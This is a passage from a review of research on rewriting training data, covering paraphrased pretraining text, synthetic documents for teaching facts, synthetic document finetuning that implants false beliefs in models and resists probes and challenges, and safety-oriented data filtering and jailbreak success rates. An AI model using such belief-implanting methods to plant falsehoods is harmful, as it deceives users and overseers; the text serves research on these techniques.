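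On five benchmarks of specialized knowledge, the average rose from 43.1% to 45.5%, about what an outside model had reached with a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Maini and colleagues conclude that rephrasing speeds up learning but cannot add new knowledge. Their largest gain may be an exception. It was on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions, and the score rose from 34.1% to 44.0% with rewritten text alone. They suspect that the rewriting model had corrected misconceptions in the text. If so, the student learned something that was not in the source.

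### Changing the format

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many rewriting instructions under the same conditions. They had Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters, rewrite the most educational pages of FineWeb. They then trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, is the closest of the 12 to a test of factual recall.

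| Training text | Average score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| The FineWeb pages, not rewritten | 11.82 | 11.62 |
| DCLM, another web corpus, not rewritten | 13.77 | 13.76 |
| Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 | 11.77 |
| Condensed paraphrase | 13.17 | 12.61 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 | 14.42 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.45 | 13.46 |
| Varied question-answer pairs | 14.58 | 12.03 |
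| Table with one question | 14.83 | 15.45 |
| Math problem with solution | 15.31 | 14.50 |

Niklaus and colleagues found that plain paraphrasing of FineWeb pages raised the average score by about 1.3 points over the same pages left alone, though it made almost no difference on TriviaQA. Switching from FineWeb to DCLM raised the average more. They use DCLM as their baseline because it was the best of the unrewritten corpora, so plain paraphrasing shows no gain over the baseline.

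The averages also overstate how much rewriting teaches a student about the world. About three fifths of the math format's lead over DCLM comes from SQuAD, a reading test that supplies a passage with each question, so a student can improve on it without storing more facts. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that merely looks more like the benchmarks.

Changing a passage's format can discard many of its facts. For example, the Varga passage could become this math problem: "A tide-keeper published tables for nineteen years, and four years of them were wrong. How many years were right?" The problem leaves out the letter, the harbor board and the dismissal. Surprisingly, math problems still raised TriviaQA scores by almost three points over the unrewritten pages, while question-answer pairs, which can keep far more of a page's facts, raised them by only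 0.4. Some of the gain probably comes from the model getting better at answering questions rather than from storing more answers.

Rewriting can also turn pages that developers would normally discard into useful training data. Replacing half of the good FineWeb text with poor pages rewritten as tutorials raised the average score from 11.82 to 12.99.

### How good the rewriting model has to be

Increasing the rewriting model's size beyond a billion parameters usually brought little benefit. With the math instruction, the student scored 13.80 when the rewriting model had 270 million parameters, 15.31 when it had a billion, and between 14.68 and 15.06 when it had 4, 12 or 27 billion. The pattern was similar for students with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Their best result, from the 12-billion-parameter rewriting model, was only 0.21 points above that of the smallest adequate one, which is about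 how much scores varied between runs that differed only in random seed. The exception was an elaborate instruction to plan and reflect before rewriting, for which a 4-billion-parameter model did better than one with a billion.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found a higher threshold. Text from a rewriting model with 8 billion parameters was consistently better than text from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion brought no further gain. The study used different models and instructions, and it scored the trained models on predicting unseen text instead of on benchmarks. In both studies, increasing the rewriting model's size stopped helping beyond some point, which makes sense if the model works from the source page and needs little knowledge of its own.

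The variety of the rewritten text may matter more than the size of the model that writes it. Averaged over the four new formats, students scored 16.55 with text from SmolLM2, a small open model, and 14.49 with text from Qwen 3, although both rewriting models had 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen 3 followed instructions better. All of its math outputs that Niklaus and colleagues examined contained a problem and a solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. But of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 opened the same way, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. The researchers call this uniformity "template collapse" and blame it for the lower scores. This explanation would fit the biography experiments, in which varied wording helped. However, SmolLM2 had also been fine-tuned on rewriting tasks, which could have improved its text in other ways.

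Generating WRAP's 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, more than training one of the students. Using a small rewriting model reduces the compute needed. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four formats, in about 14,700 GPU hours. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU hours.

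### Training on rewritten text alone

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, left out the original pages and trained students only on rewritten ones. They compared two rewriting methods: RePro, which aims to stay faithful to the page, and ReWire, which expands on its main points. Students with 7 billion parameters scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Original text | RePro | ReWire |
|---|---|---|---|
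| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 27.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 29.7% | 30.7% | 31.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 52.6% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 72.3% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 44.8% | 43.3% | 45.0% |

Rewriting tended to help with knowledge and hurt with ordinary language, and smaller students mostly showed the same pattern. The losses are more convincing than the gains, because HellaSwag scores fell by more than five points with either method, while MMLU scores of about 30% were not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues suggest that synthetic text has less linguistic variety than the web, and that structured formats break up reasoning that flows naturally in prose.

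The gains on knowledge tests may not come from the source pages. Huang and colleagues had a stronger model compare text before and after rewriting, and found that ReWire lost information and introduced errors more often than RePro. ReWire also scored higher on the knowledge tests. A rewriting model that expands a page freely can add facts from its own training, and benchmark scores don't distinguish those from facts that were on the page.

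Mixing original text back in repairs most of the damage. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, tutorials alone scored 12.32, and tutorials mixed with original pages scored 14.30. The quality of the original text matters, however. Huang and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen pages could produce a student no better than one trained on unrewritten text, while both methods beat unrewritten text when the added pages were chosen for quality. Their own system, DataOrchestra, uses a small model to decide whether to drop each piece of text, leave it alone, delete some lines, repair it or expand it. It dropped or left alone about 35% of the pieces, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the result averaged 47.7%.

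The best proportion of rewritten text depends on the goal. Kang and colleagues, who trained more than 1,000 models, got the most accurate predictions of unseen text with about 30% rewritten text. A model trained on one third rewritten text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to match one trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Niklaus and colleagues got the best benchmark scores with 60–80% rewritten text. Question-filled text is closer to a benchmark than to a typical web page, so it is not surprising that the best proportion differs between the two measures.

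### The value of a paraphrased token

Because a developer can also reuse a page by simply repeating it, paraphrasing has to beat another epoch. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared the two with a single formula, which they call the Compute-Data scaling law. It predicts a student's *held-out loss*, a measure of how badly the student predicts text that it did not train on:

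L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of original tokens, and D′ the number of extra tokens, which are either repeats or paraphrases. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. The quantity of interest, η, is how useful an extra token is compared with a new one, so a paraphrase is as good as new text when η is 1 and useless when η is 0.

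The value falls as a developer adds more extra text. With r = D′/D, the ratio of extra to original text,

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

When r is small, η is close to 1. As r grows, the total contribution ηr levels off at R*. If R* is 4, repeating a corpus any number of times adds no more than four fresh corpora of the same size would.

Qin and colleagues found that this ceiling depends on the size of the model and on the number of original tokens per parameter:

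R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

From training runs with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, they estimated ln K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30 for paraphrases, and 10.93, −0.42 and −0.41 for repetition. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 50 million parameters, paraphrases then have

ln R* = 30.50 − 1.52 × ln 20 − 1.30 × ln 50,000,000 ≈ 2.90

so R* is about 18. The same calculation gives these values:

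| Model and type of extra text | Ceiling R* | η when D′ = D | η when D′ = 4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, paraphrases | 18 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 50 million parameters, repetition | 11 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 600 million parameters, paraphrases | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 600 million parameters, repetition | 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The larger model would have 12 billion original tokens. Paraphrases, however many, would be worth at most about 9 billion fresh tokens to it, while repetition could be worth up to 48 billion. The figure of 0.88 for one extra epoch is within the range that Chai and Xiong found. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better for models above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues extrapolate from the curves to conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective from 7 billion parameters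 upward or with large amounts of data, but their largest model has less than a tenth of that many parameters.

The researchers' choice of paraphrases probably put paraphrasing at a disadvantage. SmolLM2 turned the pages into questions, math problems, lists of frequently asked questions and tables, up to 16 per page, but the researchers measured how well the students predicted ordinary web text. Paraphrases in plain prose might have done better on that measure. In the paraphrase runs, the students also trained on each original page only once, although a developer could both repeat and paraphrase pages. The formula also can't represent harm from extra epochs, which occurred in some of the experiments on repetition.

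In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text for the best number of epochs gave a held-out loss of 3.55. Adding up to 32 Wikipedia-style rephrasings of each page reduced the loss to 3.41, as if the corpus had been 1.48 times as large. That figure rose to 1.64 when they joined all the versions of a page into one long document, and to 1.80 when they instead inserted model-written explanations between the parts of the original.

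Kim and colleagues also found that a student five times larger gained more from rephrasing. This is consistent with the scaling law, in which R* for paraphrases declines with model size when the corpus grows along with the model. Kim and colleagues kept the corpus fixed, and in that case R* rises slightly with model size, as N^(σ−ρ), or N^0.22. In both results, paraphrases are most useful when text is scarce for the size of the model.

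### Kimi K2 and factual questions

The Kimi Team compared repetition and rephrasing on a much larger model. They took an early version of Kimi K2, trained it on encyclopedia-style text in three ways, and tested it on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Training text | Epochs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.94% |

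Training on rephrased text clearly worked better than repeating the original, but more than two thirds of the gain came from replacing the original with a single rephrasing, repeated just as often. Variety therefore explains less of the gain than one might expect. The single rephrasing may have helped because it stated facts more plainly or dropped clutter, or because the rewriting model added facts of its own. The Kimi Team does not name that model or report how much results varied between runs. In practice, the team rephrased each large corpus at most twice.

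Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. If the scaling law held at that size, paraphrases would provide almost no benefit. The results may conflict because they use different measures. Held-out loss averages over every token of ordinary text, and knowing why Ilse Varga lost her post would help predict very few of them. Good prediction also does not guarantee recall, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with biographies that were each written in only one wording.

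Qin and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They measured how well their students predicted the correct answers to TriviaQA questions, and found the same relationship between this measure and held-out loss whether the students trained on repeated or paraphrased text. If paraphrasing had a special benefit for facts, the students trained on paraphrases should have done better than their held-out loss predicted. However, the students ranged from 14 million to 600 million parameters, and a trend across that range could hide a difference as small as Kimi K2's five points. The questions also covered general knowledge, not the pages that the researchers had paraphrased.

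Model size could matter too, but how the text was rewritten may matter as much. The Kimi Team asked for faithful restatements of knowledge-rich text and checked them against the source. Qin and colleagues used a small model to turn general web pages into formats that can lose most of a page's facts. A fair test would train the same student models on each kind of rewritten text, then measure held-out loss and ask questions about the pages. Until someone runs that test, it would be premature to avoid faithful paraphrases of important facts because of the scaling law, or to paraphrase a whole web corpus because of Kimi K2's result.

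### Missing tests of verbatim memorization

None of these experiments measured how much the student models memorized verbatim. Two papers ran related checks, but on the training text rather than the models. Maini and colleagues tested for leakage, by which they meant information added by the rewriting model, by using sentence embeddings to compare the meanings of original and rewritten passages. Niklaus and colleagues searched their corpora for runs of words from benchmark questions and found slightly fewer in the rewritten text than in its source.

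In experiments with planted text, Shilov and colleagues estimated that a paraphrase adds 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. If the same held for Kimi K2, ten rephrasings would make the model memorize the original wording roughly as strongly as one to three exact copies would. But most pipelines also include original pages, which the model can still memorize, especially if deduplication missed other copies.

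Rewriting also creates new wording that the student can memorize. In the Kimi Team's second set-up, the student trained ten times on the same rephrasing, so it might recite that version even if a test based on the original detected no memorization. To find out what a student can reproduce, a developer would have to prompt it with openings from both versions.

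## Teaching existing models new facts with synthetic documents

To teach a model a small collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, developers usually train a pretrained model further. The collection may state each fact only once, and the biography experiments showed that a model can do little with a fact it has seen in only one wording. Developers therefore use a rewriting model to expand the collection before training. Safety researchers deliberately use the same approach to teach models false claims.

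### Writing about every connection

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, worked with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all, from a reading test called QuALITY. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. A rewriting model, GPT-4 Turbo, lists an article's entities: the people, places, objects and ideas that matter in it.
2. The same model gets the article again with two or three of those entities and writes about how they relate to each other in the article. It repeats this for other pairs and triplets.
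3. The student trains on the resulting texts, mixed with some ordinary web text to protect its general abilities.

The rewriting model might list five entities from the Varga passage: Varga, the tide station, the gauge, the tables and the harbor board. These make ten pairs and ten triplets. A text about Varga and the board would link her name directly to the dismissal, and a text about the board and the gauge would discuss the dismissal in relation to those two instead. An article with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, which is how 1.3 million tokens could become 455 million.

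The student was Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It answered 4,609 four-option questions without access to the articles, and its accuracy rose from 39.5% before the training to 56.2% after it. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the articles, so the rewriting model's own knowledge probably does not explain the whole gain. When the student trained on the original articles instead, it was less accurate than with no extra training. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts harmed its general command of English, and that it learned little from a single wording. Accuracy rose more slowly with simple paraphrases than with EntiGraph's texts. The researchers stopped making paraphrases at 38 million tokens, so it is unclear how much 455 million would have improved accuracy.

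The usual alternative to training is retrieval, in which a program searches the collection for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Retrieval raised the original model's accuracy to 60.4%. EntiGraph alone achieved about 80% of that improvement, and combining the two raised accuracy to 62.6%.

EntiGraph is not meant to add facts to the source. In a simple mathematical model of the method, the source states some links between entities, and a student memorizes only the links that it trains on. If the source links A to B and B to C, EntiGraph can write out the link from A to C. After t new texts, the share of all possible links that the student knows is roughly

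p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)^t)

Here p is the share that the source states, and C is the further share that follows from it. The inferable links fall into groups, where μₖ is the fraction of those links in group k and aₖ is the chance that one new text supplies a given link in that group. Links with a high aₖ appear quickly and the rest take much longer, so progress slows well before it stops. Progress can never go beyond what follows from the source. The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but its parameters are flexible enough to fit many smooth curves.

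### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to expand each document. The model first lists ways to study the text, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then applies each one separately. In one version, the prompt also describes the test the model will take. Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own training text this way, then answered 3,449 obscure SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia and a set of questions about companies' financial reports from FinanceBench. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

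| Training text | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.42% | 6.00% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 10.49% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 17.64% |
| Questions and answers | 47.87% | 17.16% |
| Active Reading | 63.33% | 26.83% |
| Active Reading, with the test described | 66.25% | 25.16% |
| No further training, documents in the prompt | 65.85% | 44.36% |

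On the Wikipedia questions, training with Active Reading worked about as well as giving the right documents to the model without this training. On FinanceBench, which also requires reasoning about the figures, providing the documents worked much better.

The model learned more from Active Reading's texts than from synthetic questions and answers, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of Active Reading's texts. In a sample of 100 questions, the synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading did. Generating the texts with a stronger model did not improve results either. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.26% when trained on texts from a 70-billion-parameter model, slightly less than when trained on its own.

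Recall fell substantially when the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set. They largely fixed this by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and by mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then expanded all 6 million articles into a trillion tokens and used these changes to train a model called WikiExpert. It scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA benchmark, compared with 7.3% for the model they started with and 17.1% for a Llama model fifty times its size.

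Later work suggests that the model may not need to invent its own strategies. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same seven instructions for every document, including to explain it like a teacher, write a case study and write a dialogue between two readers. On QuALITY, with as much synthetic text as EntiGraph, SPA reached 57.0%, compared with 56.2% for EntiGraph and 51.8% for Active Reading. SPA also used a weaker and far cheaper rewriting model than EntiGraph did. Some of the strategies that Active Reading proposed for these articles made the student perform worse than it had before this training.

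Plain paraphrasing also did better in this study than in earlier ones. With 200 short Wikipedia passages and about 4,000 synthetic tokens for each original token, paraphrases raised accuracy from 31.3% to 86.9%. SPA reached 91.3%, almost the same as giving the model the passages. Paraphrases may have worked this well because the set of passages was much smaller than the several thousand full articles in the Active Reading experiment.

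Variety mattered here too. SEAL, which trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning with the student's test scores as the reward, did best when there were only a few texts per passage. It ended at 74.2%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its texts becoming too similar.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) combines question-answer pairs with longer documents, each written around a specific question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this mixture beat retrieval on QuALITY by a relative 4.4%. Across three benchmarks and several models, the method beat retrieval in five of six settings.

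### Implanting a chosen claim

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses similar texts to make a model treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers might use it to convince a model that a test is real, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Some have also used it before reinforcement learning to change what a model associates with reward hacking. Suppose the claim is that the harbor board promoted Ilse Varga. The method, which Anthropic researchers described in April 2025, would then work as follows:

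1. A writer describes, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. The description explains why the board valued her honesty and what she did in her new post.
2. A rewriting model lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as news reports, textbooks and academic papers.
3. For each type, it proposes specific documents, such as a newspaper profile of the new chief of tides.
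4. It writes the documents, then criticizes and revises them.
5. The existing model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims this way, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model already trained as an assistant. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, at a cost of about $80, and added the same number of ordinary web pages. They compared SDF with two cheaper methods: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, and *mechanistic editing*, which directly changes the parameters that link a subject to a fact about it.

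A model that repeats a claim may have learned little beyond its wording, so the researchers measured belief depth, or how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. For the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, their tests of generality included writing software for a smart oven, advising on safety in a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They used another model to judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and excluded ambiguous answers. Models given the claim through SDF or prompting usually passed these tests, but models changed by mechanistic editing did not.

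When the researchers challenged the models, those trained with SDF mostly kept to the claim, while prompted models often gave it up. The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that asserted the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Letting a reasoning model think longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. It started with one version of the fact and ended with the other in at most about 10% of its answers.

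### Which claims take hold

The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups:

- Events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- False versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down the LIV tour in 2022.
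- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The claims in the first three groups mostly persisted when challenged, but the blatant errors often did not. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The untrained model's probabilities for the true and false answers predicted success fairly well, and better than its explicit ratings of each claim's plausibility.

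The researchers also looked inside the models with probes, the simple classifiers that Allen-Zhu and Li used on biographies. A probe trained to separate ordinary true and false statements usually classified implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the blatant errors. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones together in a smaller model and left 20 other facts alone. They trained each probe to tell false statements, including implanted ones, from true statements, and tested it on a fact it had not trained on. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the original data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

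A probe's detection of a claim does not prove that the model represented the claim as false. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

### Consistency over realism

To find out which qualities of a document matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents. Some contradicted the description of the invented world, many mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description and making them state its content clearly both helped a great deal, but making them more realistic helped much less.

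Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference either. A likely explanation is that a placeholder leaves the lesson about cakes intact, whereas a document that gives the old temperature trains the model back towards its old answer.

Synthetic documents worked better than plain explanatory text that stated the claim directly. Using more varied instructions to write the same total of 40,000 documents barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones. Similarly, a model can learn to repeat a true fact from narrow training and still fail to use it. The effect on answers usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as generating a large one, but for one blatantly false claim, using 2,000 documents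 instead of 40,000 for the same length of training reduced the success rate from 80% to 50%.

### Belief or performance

One objection is that training on documents about an invented world might teach the model to play a character who lives in that world, as assistants can do on request, while it still represents the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by comparing SDF with deliberate pretense.

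First, they told a model that had not been trained on a false claim to pretend the claim was true. It kept up the pretense well on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. They then devised situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model often returned to the truth, while models trained on synthetic documents kept treating subtle technical errors and false versions of past events as true.

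The researchers also trained models to pretend, by starting every training conversation with an instruction that labeled the facts false and told the model to treat them as true. When they removed the instruction after training, the models answered truthfully again. This shows that a model can learn to act out a claim without carrying it into ordinary conversation, whereas after SDF the claim persists without any instruction.

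Warnings in the documents did little to stop the model from learning the falsehoods. When every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to instill a falsehood, only the blatant errors became harder to implant. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF had no effect.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the model is only temporarily pretending to believe what it was trained on, but they cannot rule out a permanent pretense, because a model that never stopped pretending would pass every behavioral test. Evidence from inside the model could in principle distinguish permanent pretense from belief. That evidence most strongly supports belief for plausible claims about recent events, which even probes trained to find them could not distinguish from true claims.

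### Facts supplied in the prompt

SDF needs new documents and a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would accept any claim placed between two markers in its prompt. They put a prompt stating the claim before each training document and trained the model to predict only the document. They also included some true facts, so that the model would not learn to associate the markers with falsehood, and ordinary conversations with nothing between the markers.

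They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on about 200 to 500 documents for each of 1,025 facts. For comparison, they trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They tested the main model on claims it had not trained on, and counted a success only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates, the main model came close to the separately trained ones, except on claims about events after its original data ended, which had been the easiest to teach with ordinary SDF. The main model had no other information about such events, so it tended to accept what the prompt said.

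The shared model was also easier to talk out of a claim than the separately trained models. In one test, the user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. Across 80 claims, the shared model maintained the claim in 47% of conversations. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using a claim without citing the prompt raised this to 55%. In the main comparison on 25 claims, the separately trained models still resisted better.

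That extra training also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can learn to stop mentioning its source without treating the claim any differently. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words just after the model read a claim were words such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The shared model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so it showed almost no sign of distinguishing them.

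This evidence has limits too. Before reinforcement learning, a claim's score on the lens was unrelated to whether the shared model maintained that claim under pressure. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model acted on about 90% of the claims, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. The method seems to have taught that model to obey the markers more than to believe the claims.

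### Errors beyond the chosen claim

A model that learns an implanted claim can also learn the invented details that support it. In one description, Slocum and colleagues claimed that financial traders unconsciously favor prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, and supported this with a fictitious researcher, brain scans and a hedge fund. The trained model then cited the researcher in a plan for trading software. Models can also invent new details to defend a claim. When Sutradhar and Roger gave one of their models the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995 and asked about Apple's Californian origins, it made up a 2006 rebranding to explain the conflict.

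The model can also bring up the claim in unrelated contexts. After training on documents about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages made this less common. Starting each document with a tag that the model was not trained to predict also helped, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present.

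Training on true facts can also cause errors. While Lin and colleagues were adjusting their mixture of training text, one version of their model had learned that Geoffrey Hinton won an award but named him as the 2010 winner. He had won it in another year, according to the same document.

SDF may also make models worse at telling invented things from real ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. The average rose to 34.3% in the 25 models trained on one false claim each, although the claims had nothing to do with these names. The shared model gave 11.6%. All of them remained about 95% confident that real things were real, so a test limited to real things would have missed the damage.

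## Rewriting harmful text and adding stories about AI

Besides implanting claims to change what a model treats as true, developers edit training text to change how it behaves, including whether it insults people, helps with a crime or resists being shut down. Some rewrite harmful pages already in a corpus, and others add documents about how AI systems behave.

### Keep, delete or rewrite

Suppose a forum post explains how to rig a tide gauge so that ships run aground, and mocks the sailors who drown. A model trained on the post can learn both the method and the contempt. Deleting the post removes both, unless other pages repeat them. A rewriting model could instead turn the post into a history lesson that condemns the crime and omits the method. But most rewriting instructions ask for the content to be preserved, so the rewrite would describe the same method in more respectable prose. The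 biography experiments suggest that a model trained on several such rewrites might learn the method better than one trained on the original post.

Deletion is therefore the safer choice when the knowledge itself is dangerous. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested deletion at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document in the pretraining corpus, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus, with the same number of documents in each.

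Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, or predicting prose and code, though results in mathematics were noisier. The experiment is better evidence that deletion can be selective than that it makes a model safe, because the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, and two thirds of that advantage survived. The researchers did not test how easily someone could restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning.

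Finding the harmful documents was difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, was the best classifier on Chen and colleagues' test documents, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well. However, when they combined the two in a two-step filter, the trained model's hazardous knowledge went up slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from their test documents, which a model had written. Developers who want to rewrite harmful pages face the same problem, because they have to find those pages first.

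### Adding context to harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the rephrasing approach of WRAP to harmful text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated them according to the score:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. Its instructions were to give context before a sensitive idea, to explain why the idea is sensitive, and to make every sentence safe to read on its own. The result was about 100 billion tokens.
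- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- The same model then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

The researchers also inserted a warning token at random places in harmful text, so that the model would learn to associate the two.

In one of their examples, a web page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption and website clutter. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child as part of a painful history of racism. The new text makes the moral meaning clear, but its opening leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims. It also describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original page does not mention. A student model trained on this version might learn a better attitude to lynching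 but less about what happened in Duluth.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then fine-tuned all of them on conversations that included refusals of harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such training is harmless in itself, but earlier work had found that it can undo a model's safety training. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts with which a model complied:

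| Pretraining | After pretraining | After safety fine-tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety Pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety Pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Safety fine-tuning made all the models look almost equally safe, but the mathematics problems brought the differences back. So safety fine-tuning had hidden the effect of the pretraining text without removing it.

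SafeBeam generates text by considering several possible continuations at each step, estimating how likely each is to lead to the warning token, and discarding the riskiest half. The researchers' main result, a drop from 38.8% to about 8%, depends on SafeBeam. The data changes account for roughly half of that drop. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave SafeBeam out.

Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time and measured each model's attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning. Training only on pages with a score of 0 raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rephrased pages lowered it to 33.6%, and adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%. Adding the moral lessons lowered it to 23.0% according to the paper's chart, or 20.0% according to its text. The researchers say this last step produced the largest gain, but by either figure it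 lowered the rate less than the refusal dialogues did.

The refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, so their success is not surprising. The rephrased pages resemble it less, which makes their effect more interesting. But they also gave the model more exposure to harmful subjects than the safe pages did, and they explained the harm. Comparing them with neutral paraphrases of the same pages would show whether the explanations matter.

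The poor result for safe pages alone does not contradict Chen and colleagues. They removed text about a few kinds of weapon and tested what the model knew, while Maini and colleagues removed every page with any sign of harm and tested whether the model complied with harmful requests. A model that has never learned how to make a weapon may still agree to explain it and give a useless answer. Maini and colleagues believe their model had not learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had trained on none.

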